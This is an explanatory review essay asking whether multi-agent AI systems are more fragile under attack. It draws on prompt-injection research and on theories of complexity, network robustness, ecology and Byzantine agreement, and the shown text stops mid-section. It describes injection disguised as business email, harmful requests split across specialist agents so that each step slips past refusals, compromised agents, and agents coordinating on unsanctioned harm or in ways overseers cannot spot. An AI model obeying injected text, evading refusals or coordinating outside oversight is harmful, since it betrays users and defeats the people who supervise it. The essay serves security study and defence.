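# Are complex and multi-agent AI systems more fragile under attack?

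## What fragility under attack means for systems of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools. The model picks an action, such as searching the web or editing a file. Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text, which the model reads before picking the next action. A multi-agent system is two or more agents that pass messages, share memory or act on the same environment. Examples in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) range from trading agents negotiating on market platforms to personal assistants agreeing on a meeting time. Many agents are also part of a larger AI-enabled system, meaning any system, such as a company network or a trading pipeline, in which AI models make decisions or take actions.

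A system of AI agents is fragile under attack if a small, well-chosen disturbance can cause a large loss of safety or function. Researchers disagree about how fragile these systems are. Some expect every added agent, tool and connection to give attackers another way in and let damage spread further. Others expect a group of agents to catch its members' mistakes and keep working when one of them fails.

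### From one model to a team of agents

Suppose a firm uses a language model to help pay its suppliers. In the simplest version, a clerk types questions into a chat window and the model answers. The model reads the developer's standing instructions and the clerk's messages, and it can only reply with text. It may get a tax rule wrong, but the clerk decides whether to act on the answer before any money is sent.

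Now the firm turns the model into an agent by connecting it to tools, so that it can open the accounts inbox, look up suppliers on the web, edit the ledger and schedule payments. The agent reads emails, attachments and web pages written by strangers in the same stream as the clerk's instructions. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts agent failures by the boundary at which separation first breaks down. Connecting the model to tools adds boundaries between the agent and its tools, between a decision and its execution, and between the whole system and the outside world.

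Next the firm has one agent, the orchestrator, divide the work among separate sub-agents for reading invoices, checking suppliers and entering payments. The agents now also read messages from each other. The payment sub-agent may never see an invoice, only a sentence from the orchestrator based on the invoice reader's summary of a stranger's document. Agents can also act in a new way, because one without access to the bank can cause a payment by sending a message to one that has it.

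The last component is shared memory, a store of notes that all the agents can read and write. The system now reads text left over from earlier jobs and can write text that affects later ones. A false note about a supplier's bank account remains in the store after the email it came from is gone. Jing and colleagues point out that messages between agents can be forwarded, summarized and amplified before they reach such a store, which is how a local failure becomes a failure of the system.

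A system's topology is the pattern of which agents communicate with each other. The payment team is a star, because everything passes through one centre. In a chain, each agent works on the previous one's output, and in a mesh, every agent can message every other. In each of these arrangements, the team may also catch problems that a lone agent would miss. For example, a supplier checker that sees only the name and account number on an invoice, and none of the persuasive text around them, might stop a fraud that would have fooled a single agent.

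### Injected content, social engineering and misuse

Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in a document, web page or message that the model reads. OpenAI's public explainer, *Understanding prompt injections*, emphasizes that the attacker is a third party, neither the user nor the AI. Early systems had only one user and one AI in the conversation, so there was no third party to worry about. Models are vulnerable because they don't firmly separate text they should work on from instructions they should follow.

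According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks rely less on blunt commands and increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories and false authority. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack on ChatGPT that was written as a routine business email and worked half the time in testing. A filter that looks for suspicious strings does badly against such attacks because it would have to detect a lie, often without the necessary context.

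OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to mislead the worker, so it caps the refunds. In OpenAI's terms, an attacker needs a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). In the payments example, the inbox is the source and the bank connection is the sink. A single agent holds both, while in the team they belong to different agents. Whether that separation protects the firm depends on what the messages between the agents can carry. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

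Misuse is different, because here the user is the attacker. The clerk asks the system to invent a supplier and pay it. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, study this kind of attacker, who types harmful requests and has no access to the model's weights or the system's code. Good behaviour under misuse means refusing the user, whereas good behaviour under injection means staying loyal to the user and ignoring the stranger. A result about one therefore does not settle the other. (Terminology varies: Schroeder de Witt and colleagues count a user's own attempt to override the safety rules as "direct" prompt injection.)

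Injection can also produce a compromised agent, meaning an agent inside the system that serves the attacker. Tampering with the model or admitting an outside agent that was hostile from the start can have the same result.

### Faults, attacks and recovery

Systems of agents can fail even when nobody attacks them. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each round asked it factual questions about the originals. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The model is old and the percentages would differ today, but the experiment clearly shows a random fault, because nobody chose which facts would be lost.

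An attacker can choose inputs that fool several agents at once, so adding agents can protect a system less against attacks than against random errors. Suppose three agents check each invoice, each misses one fraud in ten, and their misses are independent. A majority vote then misses about 2.8% of frauds. But if all three run on the same model and a fraudster has found wording that fools it, the vote misses that fraud every time. This is called correlated failure, in which parts fail on the same input because they share a model, data, a credential or a service. Hammond and colleagues expect it to be common because only a few companies can afford to train the leading models, and most agents will run on one of those. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues write that security researchers usually plan for the worst case, in which all compromised parts work together under a single powerful adversary.

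The speed at which trouble spreads also matters. Tight coupling, a term from the theory of "normal accidents" in industrial plants, means a link with so little slack that trouble in one part quickly reaches the next. A payment team that settles invoices within seconds is tightly coupled, and holding new bank details for a day before using them would make it less so.

Robustness is the ability to withstand a disturbance, and recovery is the return to normal afterwards. A system can have one without the other. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) tested recovery in groups of 32 agents by removing members at random, removing the best-connected member, and swapping the model behind a quarter of the group. Work quality recovered within one round each time. That is a good result for faults, but none of the tests included an agent that stayed in the group and lied. In the payments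 example, recovering from a liar would mean finding every false note it had left in shared memory and, if possible, getting the money back.

### Three questions inside one claim

"Complex AI systems are fragile" is too broad to test. It contains at least three questions, and they call for different measurements.

1. Is a multi-agent system easier to subvert than one agent doing the same task?
2. Once something has gone wrong, does the damage spread further?
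3. Is the trouble harder for the system's operators to see and stop?

The usual measure for the first is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Each study defines that goal for itself, and the rate depends heavily on which attacks the researchers tried. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that no attack in its benchmark of 949 injected tasks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, even without the defence under test. The paper warns against reading this as immunity, because red-teaming, the authorised effort to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses, has broken every leading model it evaluated once the attackers could adapt.

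One measure of spread is error amplification, which is how much more often errors reach the final result in a multi-agent system than in a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports amplification of 17.2 times for agents that work separately and pool their outputs unchecked, and 4.4 times where an orchestrator checks the work first. These were ordinary errors, with no attacker involved. For systems under attack, it would also help to know how many agents, records or payments a single compromised agent reaches.

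There is least agreement on how to measure the third question. Hammond and colleagues consider a single agent comparatively simple to secure because there is mainly one thing to watch. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add that most deployments today let agents use a person's or a service's login, so when a chain of agents delegates work, the records may not show which of them acted. They also argue that some harmful coordination would look innocent even to an overseer who read every message. But they recommend building systems from separate modules, so that auditors can examine each agent's role and replace a faulty one. Dividing a system up can therefore make it easier or harder to oversee, depending on how operators do it.

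The answers can come apart. A star might resist most attacks at the edges and still fail completely once an attacker controls the centre.

### What a fair comparison needs

The bank connection is the main reason the full payment team looks far more dangerous than the chat window from the first step of the example, and a single agent could have that connection too. To measure what the number and arrangement of agents contribute, a test has to keep the task, the tools and the model fixed and use a single agent as the baseline. Kim and colleagues define a single agent as a system in which one model instance does all the perception, planning and action in one loop, even if it reviews its own work along the way. They complain that earlier comparisons mixed different prompts, tools and computing budgets, so nobody could separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of everything else.

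Hagag and colleagues show how to do this for security. They took existing tests of harmful requests, kept the prompts and scoring rules, and varied how the agents divided roles and tools, which agents communicated, and what each could remember. In one comparison, a single GPT-4o agent with a web browser completed 10% of the harmful tasks. When an orchestrator split the same tasks among four specialists running on the same model, the figure rose to 31%. The single-agent result is needed to tell how much of the 31% is due to the architecture. In the paper's example, the single agent sees the whole request and refuses it, while the specialists each carry out a small step that looks harmless.

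Such a test must also measure how well each version does its legitimate work. An agent that can't do its job often can't cause the harm an attacker wants either, and a system that refuses every request is secure but useless. The test must cover more than one task, too. Kim and colleagues found that, with matched budgets, going from one agent to several changed performance by amounts ranging from +80.8% on financial analysis to −70.0% on step-by-step planning, and there is no obvious reason to expect the effect on security to vary less.

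A matched comparison leaves out the risk from other changes firms make when they add agents. Firms usually add agents to take on bigger tasks with more tools, and they face the total risk, however much of it comes from the architecture.

### Who expects what

The fullest account of the risks of multi-agent systems is a Cooperative AI Foundation report by Hammond and several dozen other contributors. It describes three ways for groups of agents to fail: miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion between agents that people wanted to compete. It also lists seven risk factors that underlie these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (abilities or goals that appear only in the group), and multi-agent security. Network effects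 and multi-agent security are the most relevant to attacks. A small change to one agent or connection can alter the behaviour of the whole network, and a breach in one place can set off others that are hard to locate. The report acknowledges that it almost entirely neglects the benefits of multi-agent systems, which it says include increased robustness.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues claim that security in multi-agent systems is "non-compositional": agents that are each safe alone can form an unsafe system. If this is right, testing every agent separately can never be enough. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* offers some support. Protecting each agent individually cut successful injections to nearly zero, and every attack that still got through exploited the hand-over of data from one agent to another. Other evidence is weaker. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues for a similar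 thesis about agents' goals, but acknowledges that none of the studies it cites established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues set out to describe threats that the structure of these systems makes possible but that few people have yet seen in practice, so their catalogue is best read as a list of hypotheses.

Other researchers see the group as the safeguard. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, want AI systems to check one another as branches of government do, because "no single concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself", but they don't test this idea. Dochkina reports that agents that chose their own roles outperformed centrally directed ones by 14%, though only with strong models, and on synthetic tasks graded by another model. Zheng, Chen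 and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, found that groups of seven language-model agents often still reached the right answer with six faulty members, apparently because the models don't automatically accept wrong messages. They used ten questions per task and paired a stronger model with a weaker, more error-prone one, so the study seems to test resistance to error more than to deceit.

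The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues themselves recommend redundant roles, so that one agent can override another. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) is motivated by the hope that using several agents avoids a single point of failure, and it addresses the case where one of them deliberately sabotages the rest. Computer scientists call such an agent Byzantine. In older distributed systems, the group is guaranteed to be able to agree as long as fewer than a third of its members are Byzantine. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains why that guarantee doesn't simply carry over to AI agents. The guarantee depends on members whose behaviour is predictable and can be checked, but a language model's output varies from run to run and its reasoning is opaque. It also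 depends on the number of Byzantine members staying fixed, but that number can grow during an attack when agents read each other's messages.

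## Theories that complexity makes systems easier to break

The idea that complexity makes systems fragile is much older than AI agents. It rests mostly on four bodies of work: Charles Perrow's study of industrial accidents, the physics of networks, a model of optimised design, and a stability condition from ecology. Perrow generalised from case histories, while the other three contain results that researchers proved or computed for simplified models. None of this work was about AI agents, so it applies to them only by analogy, and only to the extent that they match the original conditions.

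### Normal accidents

Perrow, a sociologist, developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where over half of the reactor core melted. *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia entry on the theory, traces the accident to four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

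Perrow (1999), in *Normal Accidents*, places systems on two axes. The first is interactive complexity, the potential for parts to affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't readily see. Its sources include parts that sit close together, components that serve several functions, feedback loops, and instruments that measure conditions only indirectly. Perrow gives the example of a tanker accident that connected an oil tank to the engine room in a way no designer had intended. The tanker grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi, which tore a gash where the tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked around a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded.

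The second axis is coupling. The signs of tight coupling are a lack of slack, processes that can't wait, steps in a fixed order, and only one way to reach the goal. A dam is tightly coupled but not interactively complex, because a failure spreads fast but everyone can see what is happening. A university is interactively complex but loosely coupled. Its parts interact in surprising ways, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher and delay or retract a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both interactively complex and tightly coupled, and an assembly line is neither.

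Perrow argues that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Any part can fail, so designers add safeguards against the failures they foresee. In an interactively complex system, several small failures will sometimes combine in a way nobody foresaw, get past the safeguards, and confuse the operators for a while. If the system is also tightly coupled, the failures spread before the operators can understand them. The argument depends on both properties because a linear system avoids these unexpected combinations, and a loosely coupled one gives operators time to recover.

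Accidents that are unavoidable in Perrow's sense can still be rare. He calls them normal in the sense that "it is normal for us to die, but we only do it once". He attributes most accidents to preventable failures of single components, and the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters to large, avoidable mistakes, so the theory covers fewer famous disasters than its reputation suggests.

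Safeguards can add to the danger because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow cites an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety* who thought redundant components were both the main defence against failures with a common cause and the main source of them.

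Perrow also describes a dilemma between central and local control. Tight coupling favours central control because only people at the top of the organisation see the whole system, and there is no time for discussion. But interactive complexity favours leaving control to the people near a small failure, since only they can understand it. He found no clear way to have both without an expensive redesign.

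### The high-reliability reply

Other researchers studied organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, including two aircraft carriers and the US air traffic control system. In what became known as high-reliability theory, they attributed this record to training, learning from experience, and a commitment to safety at every level. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts found the US Navy's record on carriers especially hard to explain, because the crews are young and largely inexperienced and half the officers leave each year, but the ships perform very well. If good organisation can achieve this, accidents may not be inevitable.

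Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that air traffic control and aircraft carriers are neither interactively complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit and control hand-overs between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. So these examples seem to support Perrow.

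But Dulac and colleagues also find Perrow too pessimistic. They say the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy, which adds complexity. Engineers can also use less hazardous materials, remove unnecessary connections, or add interlocks that block dangerous combinations of actions, and many of these changes make a system simpler. Perrow's encyclopedia entry does recommend making systems more linear and more loosely coupled, so the disagreement is partly about how often that is practical.

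The argument over air traffic control also shows how hard complexity and coupling are to measure. Perrow lists signs of each but gives no scale for either, and two groups of specialists classified the same system differently. If a critic can reclassify any safe system as loosely coupled after the fact, no safety record can count against the theory. Dulac and colleagues add that tight coupling itself leads to interactive complexity, which would mean the two aren't independent. Perrow points to a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker that measured both for petrochemical plants and supported the theory, but it covered only one industry.

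Teams of AI agents have several of the features on Perrow's list. Agents that share a model or a memory store have a common point of failure, and an orchestrator that reads only summaries has indirect information. The number of agents may matter less than expected, since Perrow doesn't equate complexity with having many parts. Twenty agents that pass a fixed form down a chain could be more linear than three agents that all write to the same memory. All of this is analogy, because Perrow's cases are industrial plants, ships and aircraft, and they can't be used to estimate how often agent teams fail.

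### Networks with hubs

The theory of network attack tolerance is easier to test because its claims are numerical. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) compared two kinds of network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the first, they placed links at random, so most nodes had about four. They grew the second one node at a time and made each new node more likely to link to nodes that already had many links, which produced a few hubs with very many links. Physicists call such networks scale-free because the share of nodes with *k* links falls as a power of *k*, so there is no typical number of links.

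The researchers then removed nodes, either at random or starting with the most connected. They measured the average length of the shortest path between two nodes and the share of nodes they had to remove before the network broke into small fragments. They repeated the test on a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes and on a sample of 325,729 web pages.

| Network | Random removal | Removal of the most connected nodes |
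|---|---|---|
| Random links | Paths lengthen steadily; breaks up at about 28% | Much the same |
| Hubs (scale-free) | Paths unchanged at 5%; shrinks slowly without breaking up | Path length doubles at 5%; breaks up at about 18% |
| Internet map | Paths unchanged at 2.5% | Path length more than triples at 2.5%; breaks up at about 3% |
| Web sample | Stays connected at high rates of loss | Breaks up at about 6.7% |

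Removing nodes at random mostly hits those with few links, which hardly any paths run through. Removing the hubs takes away the shortcuts that hold the network together. In a network with no hubs to begin with, an attacker gains almost nothing by choosing targets. The result is therefore about unequal connections and doesn't show that large or complicated networks are fragile in general.

Albert and colleagues concluded that the Internet has this weakness. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues disagree in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* (2005). They point out that you can't work out where the well-connected nodes are from the number of links each node has. A router can handle only so much traffic, so the more links it has, the less traffic each link can carry. Engineers therefore build the core from routers with a few fast links, and put routers with many links at the edge, where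 losing one disconnects only local users.

To show the difference, they compared small model networks whose nodes had the same numbers of links. One had its hubs in the centre, while another followed the design of Abilene, the backbone of a US academic network, and had them at the edge. The Abilene-style network could carry over 100 times as much traffic as the hub-centred one and tolerated the loss of its most important routers. Even after heavy damage, it did better than the intact hub-centred network.

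Albert and colleagues used a map of connections between the separately run networks that make up the Internet, while Doyle and colleagues studied the physical routers. The critique therefore does not invalidate the calculation for that map, but it undermines the conclusion that knocking out a few hubs would break up the physical Internet. Even so, *Towards attack tolerant networks* (2019) still treats the router network's weakness to targeted attack as established.

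Doyle and colleagues argue that the Internet's real fragility lies in components that "fail on", meaning that they keep running but misuse the mechanisms that make the network robust, as worms, spam and denial-of-service attacks do. Its protocols cope well with components that "fail off", or disappear.

For AI agents, the extreme case of a network with a hub is the star topology, where the orchestrator is the hub. But an attacker will usually want to control the orchestrator and keep it running. This is a case of failing on, which the removal experiments don't model.

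### Cascades between dependent networks

Networks can also depend on each other. Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled two networks, A and B, in which every node relied on one partner in the other network. They removed some nodes from A at random, and the partners of those nodes in B stopped working. Any node cut off from the main cluster of its own network also stopped working, and so did its partner. The failures went back and forth between the networks until no more nodes failed.

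The model has an exact solution for networks with randomly placed links. A single network of this kind can form a large connected cluster if its nodes average more than one link, but two dependent networks need an average of about 2.46. If nodes average four links, a single network keeps its large cluster until it has lost 75% of its nodes at random, while the dependent pair collapses after losing about 39%.

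Dependent networks also fail abruptly, whereas an isolated network declines gradually, according to the review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020). In the example with four links, about 31% of the nodes still work just before the critical point and practically none just after it. An operator watching the share of working nodes might get little warning.

Hubs protect a single network against random loss of nodes, but they weaken a pair of networks that depend on each other. A hub in one network may rely on a poorly connected node in the other, and for a given average number of links, a network with more hubs also has more nodes with very few links.

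The proof holds for infinitely large networks in which every node depends completely on exactly one randomly chosen partner, but real systems often have backups and substitutes. Perrow gives the example of the year 2000 computer bug, which many people feared would set off failures across the world's interconnected systems. Many failures occurred, but they stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. Extensive repairs beforehand also helped.

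The closest parallel for agents would be a company whose agents manage the servers they run on. Most agent systems depend on outside services, such as a model provider, that don't depend on them. They can still fail together when the provider fails, but failures wouldn't pass back and forth as they do in the theoretical model.

### Designs that fit the expected shocks

Engineers don't connect things at random, and Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* studies how good design affects fragility. Its example is a forest on a 32-by-32 grid, where each square is empty or holds a tree. A spark lands on one square, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards.

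If a forester plants at random, the yield rises with the density of trees until the trees form one connected mass, after which a single spark can burn most of the forest. A designer who knows where sparks usually land can get a much higher yield. Carlson and Doyle added trees one at a time, each where it would most increase the expected yield. This produced compact stands separated by firebreaks, with yields above 90%. The firebreaks were concentrated where sparks were common, leaving large unbroken stands where sparks were rare.

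That forest is robust to the sparks it was designed for but very sensitive to other changes. One stray tree in a firebreak lets the fire through. If sparks start landing evenly across the grid, large fires become more common than small ones. A randomly planted forest has lower yields, but small changes in the planting don't alter its pattern of fires. Carlson and Doyle call this combination of high performance and hidden weakness highly optimised tolerance.

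In this model, the weakness comes from maximising the average yield, and a designer with a more cautious goal could optimise without producing it. Carlson and Doyle note that engineers often accept less than the peak yield to protect against design flaws or extra sparks. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (2002) shows that a design chosen to avoid total ruin is more robust than Carlson and Doyle's, even if nobody makes mistakes. Carlson and Doyle warn that their model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system".

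Defences against prompt injection could fail in a similar way. A filter tuned to known attacks may do very well on a test set but poorly against an attack in a new style, such as the routine business email that worked against ChatGPT. The forest model gives a reason to expect this gap but can't predict its size.

### May's stability condition

In 1972 the ecologist Robert May challenged the common belief that rich ecosystems are more stable than simple ones. He imagined an ecosystem at equilibrium, with every population steady, and asked whether it would return there after a small disturbance. Near equilibrium, the disturbances follow a linear equation, d*x*/d*t* = *Mx*. Here *x* is the list of deviations from normal, and each entry of the matrix *M* is the effect of one species on another. May filled in the interactions at random and found that a large system is almost certainly stable if

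σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is greater than 1. As Jacquet (2016) defines the terms, S is the number of species, C is the connectance (the probability that any two species interact), and σ is the standard deviation of the interaction strengths. The 1 on the right is the rate at which each species would return to normal on its own. May set that rate to 1 for all species, and in the general form it is a variable, *d*.

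Roughly speaking, each species is affected by about S × C others. These effects are random in sign, so they partly cancel, and their combined size grows with the square root of their number. The system becomes unstable when the combined effect outweighs each species' tendency to return to normal. *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (Thorne, 2026) gives the exact version: the eigenvalues of the interaction matrix fill a disc of radius σ√(SC), and stability requires *d* to be larger than that radius.

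*Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2011) gives an example with σ = 0.5 and C = 0.1. The system is stable when σ√(SC) is below 1, where S is the number of species. With 10 species, the value is 0.5 × √1 = 0.5, and the system is stable. With 40, it is 0.5 × √4 = 1, which is the limit. With 90, it is 1.5, and even a tiny disturbance grows.

Yet large, complex ecosystems such as tropical forests and coral reefs exist. One reason is that species don't interact at random. Allesina and Tang kept the average size of the interactions the same but arranged them in predator–prey pairs, in which one species gains and the other loses. The limit for stability rose from 40 species to 304. When they used a mixture of pairs that help each other and pairs that harm each other, it fell to 15. Those pairs amplify a disturbance, while predator–prey pairs damp it, because an increase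 in prey leads to more predators, which then eat more of the prey.

More realistic structure doesn't always make a system more stable. In one set of simulations by Allesina and Tang, the largest system with at least an even chance of stability had 26 species when interactions were random and 148 when they were predator–prey pairs. The number fell to 75 when the pairs were arranged into a commonly used model of a food web, and it was 8 when all interactions were mutually helpful. The abstract of *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* states that predator–prey networks can be arbitrarily large and still stable if the pairs are "tightly coupled". The phrase there describes a link between two species' effects on each other, which stabilises the system, nearly the opposite of what tight coupling does in Perrow's theory.

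Kirk (2015), in *Conditional Random Matrix Ensembles and the Stability of Dynamical Systems*, objects to applying May's result to systems whose interactions aren't independent draws from one distribution. Ignoring the structure of these interactions can make the prediction too pessimistic, even for very small systems. Thorne tests a given system directly. In the simplest version of his test, the equal and opposite part of each predator–prey interaction cancels out, so only the remaining imbalance can cause instability. The system is certainly stable if that imbalance is smaller than the weakest self-regulation of any species. He suggests asking which structures let systems stay stable as they grow.

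May's theorem and its extensions are sound mathematics, and Allesina and Tang note that their criteria apply to any system of differential equations at an equilibrium. But a group of language-model agents exchanging text has no obvious equilibrium, and it isn't clear what σ would measure. The theorem doesn't establish that agents endorsing each other's work behave like mutually helpful species, or that an agent checking another's work behaves like a predator, though these comparisons may be useful hypotheses about design.

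### What an attacker changes

Most of these theories assume that failures happen by chance, and chance rarely produces the combination needed for a catastrophe. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people, the US government counted 17 releases with the same catastrophic potential at American plants over 20 years. None caused a comparable disaster, because the other necessary conditions were missing. Perrow similarly thinks system accidents are rare because everything has to come together in just the right way.

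An attacker can deliberately create some of the conditions that lead to a disaster. Suppose a disaster requires four independent conditions, each of which holds one time in a hundred. All four coincide by chance once in a hundred million occasions, but an attacker who can arrange three of them succeeds about once in a hundred attempts. A long record without accidents is therefore weak evidence that a system can resist attack.

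The same applies to the optimised forest. Leaving large unbroken stands where lightning rarely strikes is sensible against lightning, but an arsonist would start a fire there. In the network experiments, the attacker removes the hubs first, which requires knowing how many links every node has. Real attackers may have to find that out, and keeping the information from them can give some protection.

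A system that satisfies May's condition recovers from every small enough disturbance, including one that an attacker has chosen carefully. To prevent recovery, the attacker would need to cause a disturbance so large that the linear equation no longer applies, or change the system's interactions.

None of the models includes a member that stays in the system and deceives the others, and neither do Dochkina's recovery tests. A compromised orchestrator would keep assigning tasks, so its sub-agents would have no missing node to route around.

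## Theories that redundancy and self-organisation make systems robust

The case for robustness rests on two ideas. The first is that a group without a controller has no centre to capture and can rearrange itself when a part fails. The second is that a group with spare members can outvote the bad ones. There are exact theorems for the second idea, including one about members that stay in the system and lie, a case that the models of hubs and cascades leave out.

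### Order without a controller

Self-organisation is order that arises from local interactions, with nobody directing the whole. Starlings, for example, fly in a flock because each bird adjusts to its neighbours. No bird leads the flock, so a hawk can't scatter it by catching a leader.

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, gave a general argument for expecting such order. A system that follows fixed rules changes state until it reaches an equilibrium, where it stays. Most states aren't equilibria, so the system leaves many states and settles in a few. In a passage quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization*, Ashby calls this a form of selection and concludes that such systems will develop "organisms that are adapted to their environments". On this view, a system becomes orderly and robust without a designer because the states that last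 are the ones that resist disturbance.

Some chaotic systems are exceptions to this argument because they never settle and wander through nearly all their possible states, according to *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, a notebook entry on his work. Ashby was also stricter about the idea than many who took it up. In *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), he denied that any system changes its own organisation in the strict sense. His homeostat, a machine that kept itself within safe limits, could adapt only because its design included a mechanism that rearranged its connections at random.

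Ashby's work helped inspire *The Origins of Order* by the biologist Stuart Kauffman. Kauffman's best-known model is a network of switches wired at random, a rough picture of genes turning each other on and off. When each switch responds to two others, the network usually settles into a short repeating cycle and usually returns to it after someone flips a switch, but when each switch responds to many others, the effects of one flip tend to spread through the network. In this model, stability arises without design only when connections are sparse, which fits May's result for ecosystems.

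Neither theory implies that the stable state is a good one. Suppose all but one of the agents in the payment team have accepted a false bank account for a supplier, and they cite one another's notes as confirmation. This is also an equilibrium, and the team's resistance to disturbance now makes it harder for the one agent with the right account to correct the others. Agents can also organise themselves around a purpose that nobody approved. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) mentions the 2026 Hugging Face hack, in which hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had sanctioned.

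### Self-organised criticality

Some systems organise themselves into a state where large failures are normal. *Self-Organized Criticality* (Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld, 1987) introduced the idea, and the standard example is a sandpile. Someone drops grains one at a time onto a grid. When a square holds four grains, it topples and passes one to each neighbour, which may topple in turn. Grains that reach the edge fall off. At first, most grains disturb very little. Eventually the pile reaches a state in which the next grain may move nothing or start an avalanche across the whole grid, and avalanches have no typical size.

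Physicists call a system critical when it is in transition between two phases. The textbook chapter *Chapter 9. Self-Organized Criticality* gives the example of water at its freezing point. Someone has to set the temperature exactly to make water critical, but the sandpile reaches a critical state on its own. Unlike Carlson and Doyle's forest, where large fires came from a design fitted to the wrong sparks, the sandpile has no design.

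The claim in the 1987 paper's abstract covers dynamical systems with spatial extent in general. In *Self-organized criticality*, Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1988) limited it to "certain extended dissipative dynamical systems", meaning systems spread out in space that lose energy. A group of agents might resemble a sandpile if work or errors built up in each agent until it passed them on in a burst. This is a hypothesis, and the theory gives no reason to expect every group without a controller to behave this way.

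### Antifragility

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former trader, goes beyond robustness and calls a system antifragile if shocks improve it. Under his mathematical definition, such a system gains more from variation than it loses, within some range of shocks. One can test for this by comparing the effect of a medium shock with the average effect of a weaker and a stronger one. Suppose a medium attack costs a firm $10,000, a weak one costs nothing and a strong one costs $100,000. The weak and strong attacks cost $50,000 on average, more than the medium one, so variation hurts this firm and it is fragile.

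A firm could become antifragile by learning enough from weak attacks to stop strong ones. To do that, it has to notice an attack, survive it, and make a repair that also works against other attacks. Language models don't normally make such repairs unaided, because a successful injection leaves the model's weights unchanged. People have to retrain the model or change the system around it. The qualification "within some range" excludes any attack that ruins the firm.

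### The jury theorem

Redundancy has a stronger foundation. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority can be far more reliable than its members. If each of *n* voters is right with probability *p*, and *n* is odd, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. With *p* = 0.7, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three voters, 90% with nine, and about 98% with 25. The probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

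*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's assumptions: the voters are equally competent, they do better than chance, they don't influence each other, and each picks one of exactly two options. Under attack, doing better than chance matters as much as independence, because adding voters makes the majority less accurate when each voter is right less than half the time. If each voter is right only 30% of the time on some kind of question, a majority of nine is right about 10% of the time. Voters can be excellent on average and still be this bad on the questions an attacker chooses.

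### Agreement among traitors

Condorcet's voters make honest mistakes, but Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, allowed some members of a group to lie, tell different people different lies, and collude. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and the commander or any of the lieutenants may be a traitor. A solution must guarantee that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

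With three generals, a single traitor can prevent this. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 says he received "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying, or the commander sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 can't tell which, and has to attack in case the commander is loyal. If the commander is the traitor, the same reasoning makes Lieutenant 2 retreat, and the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

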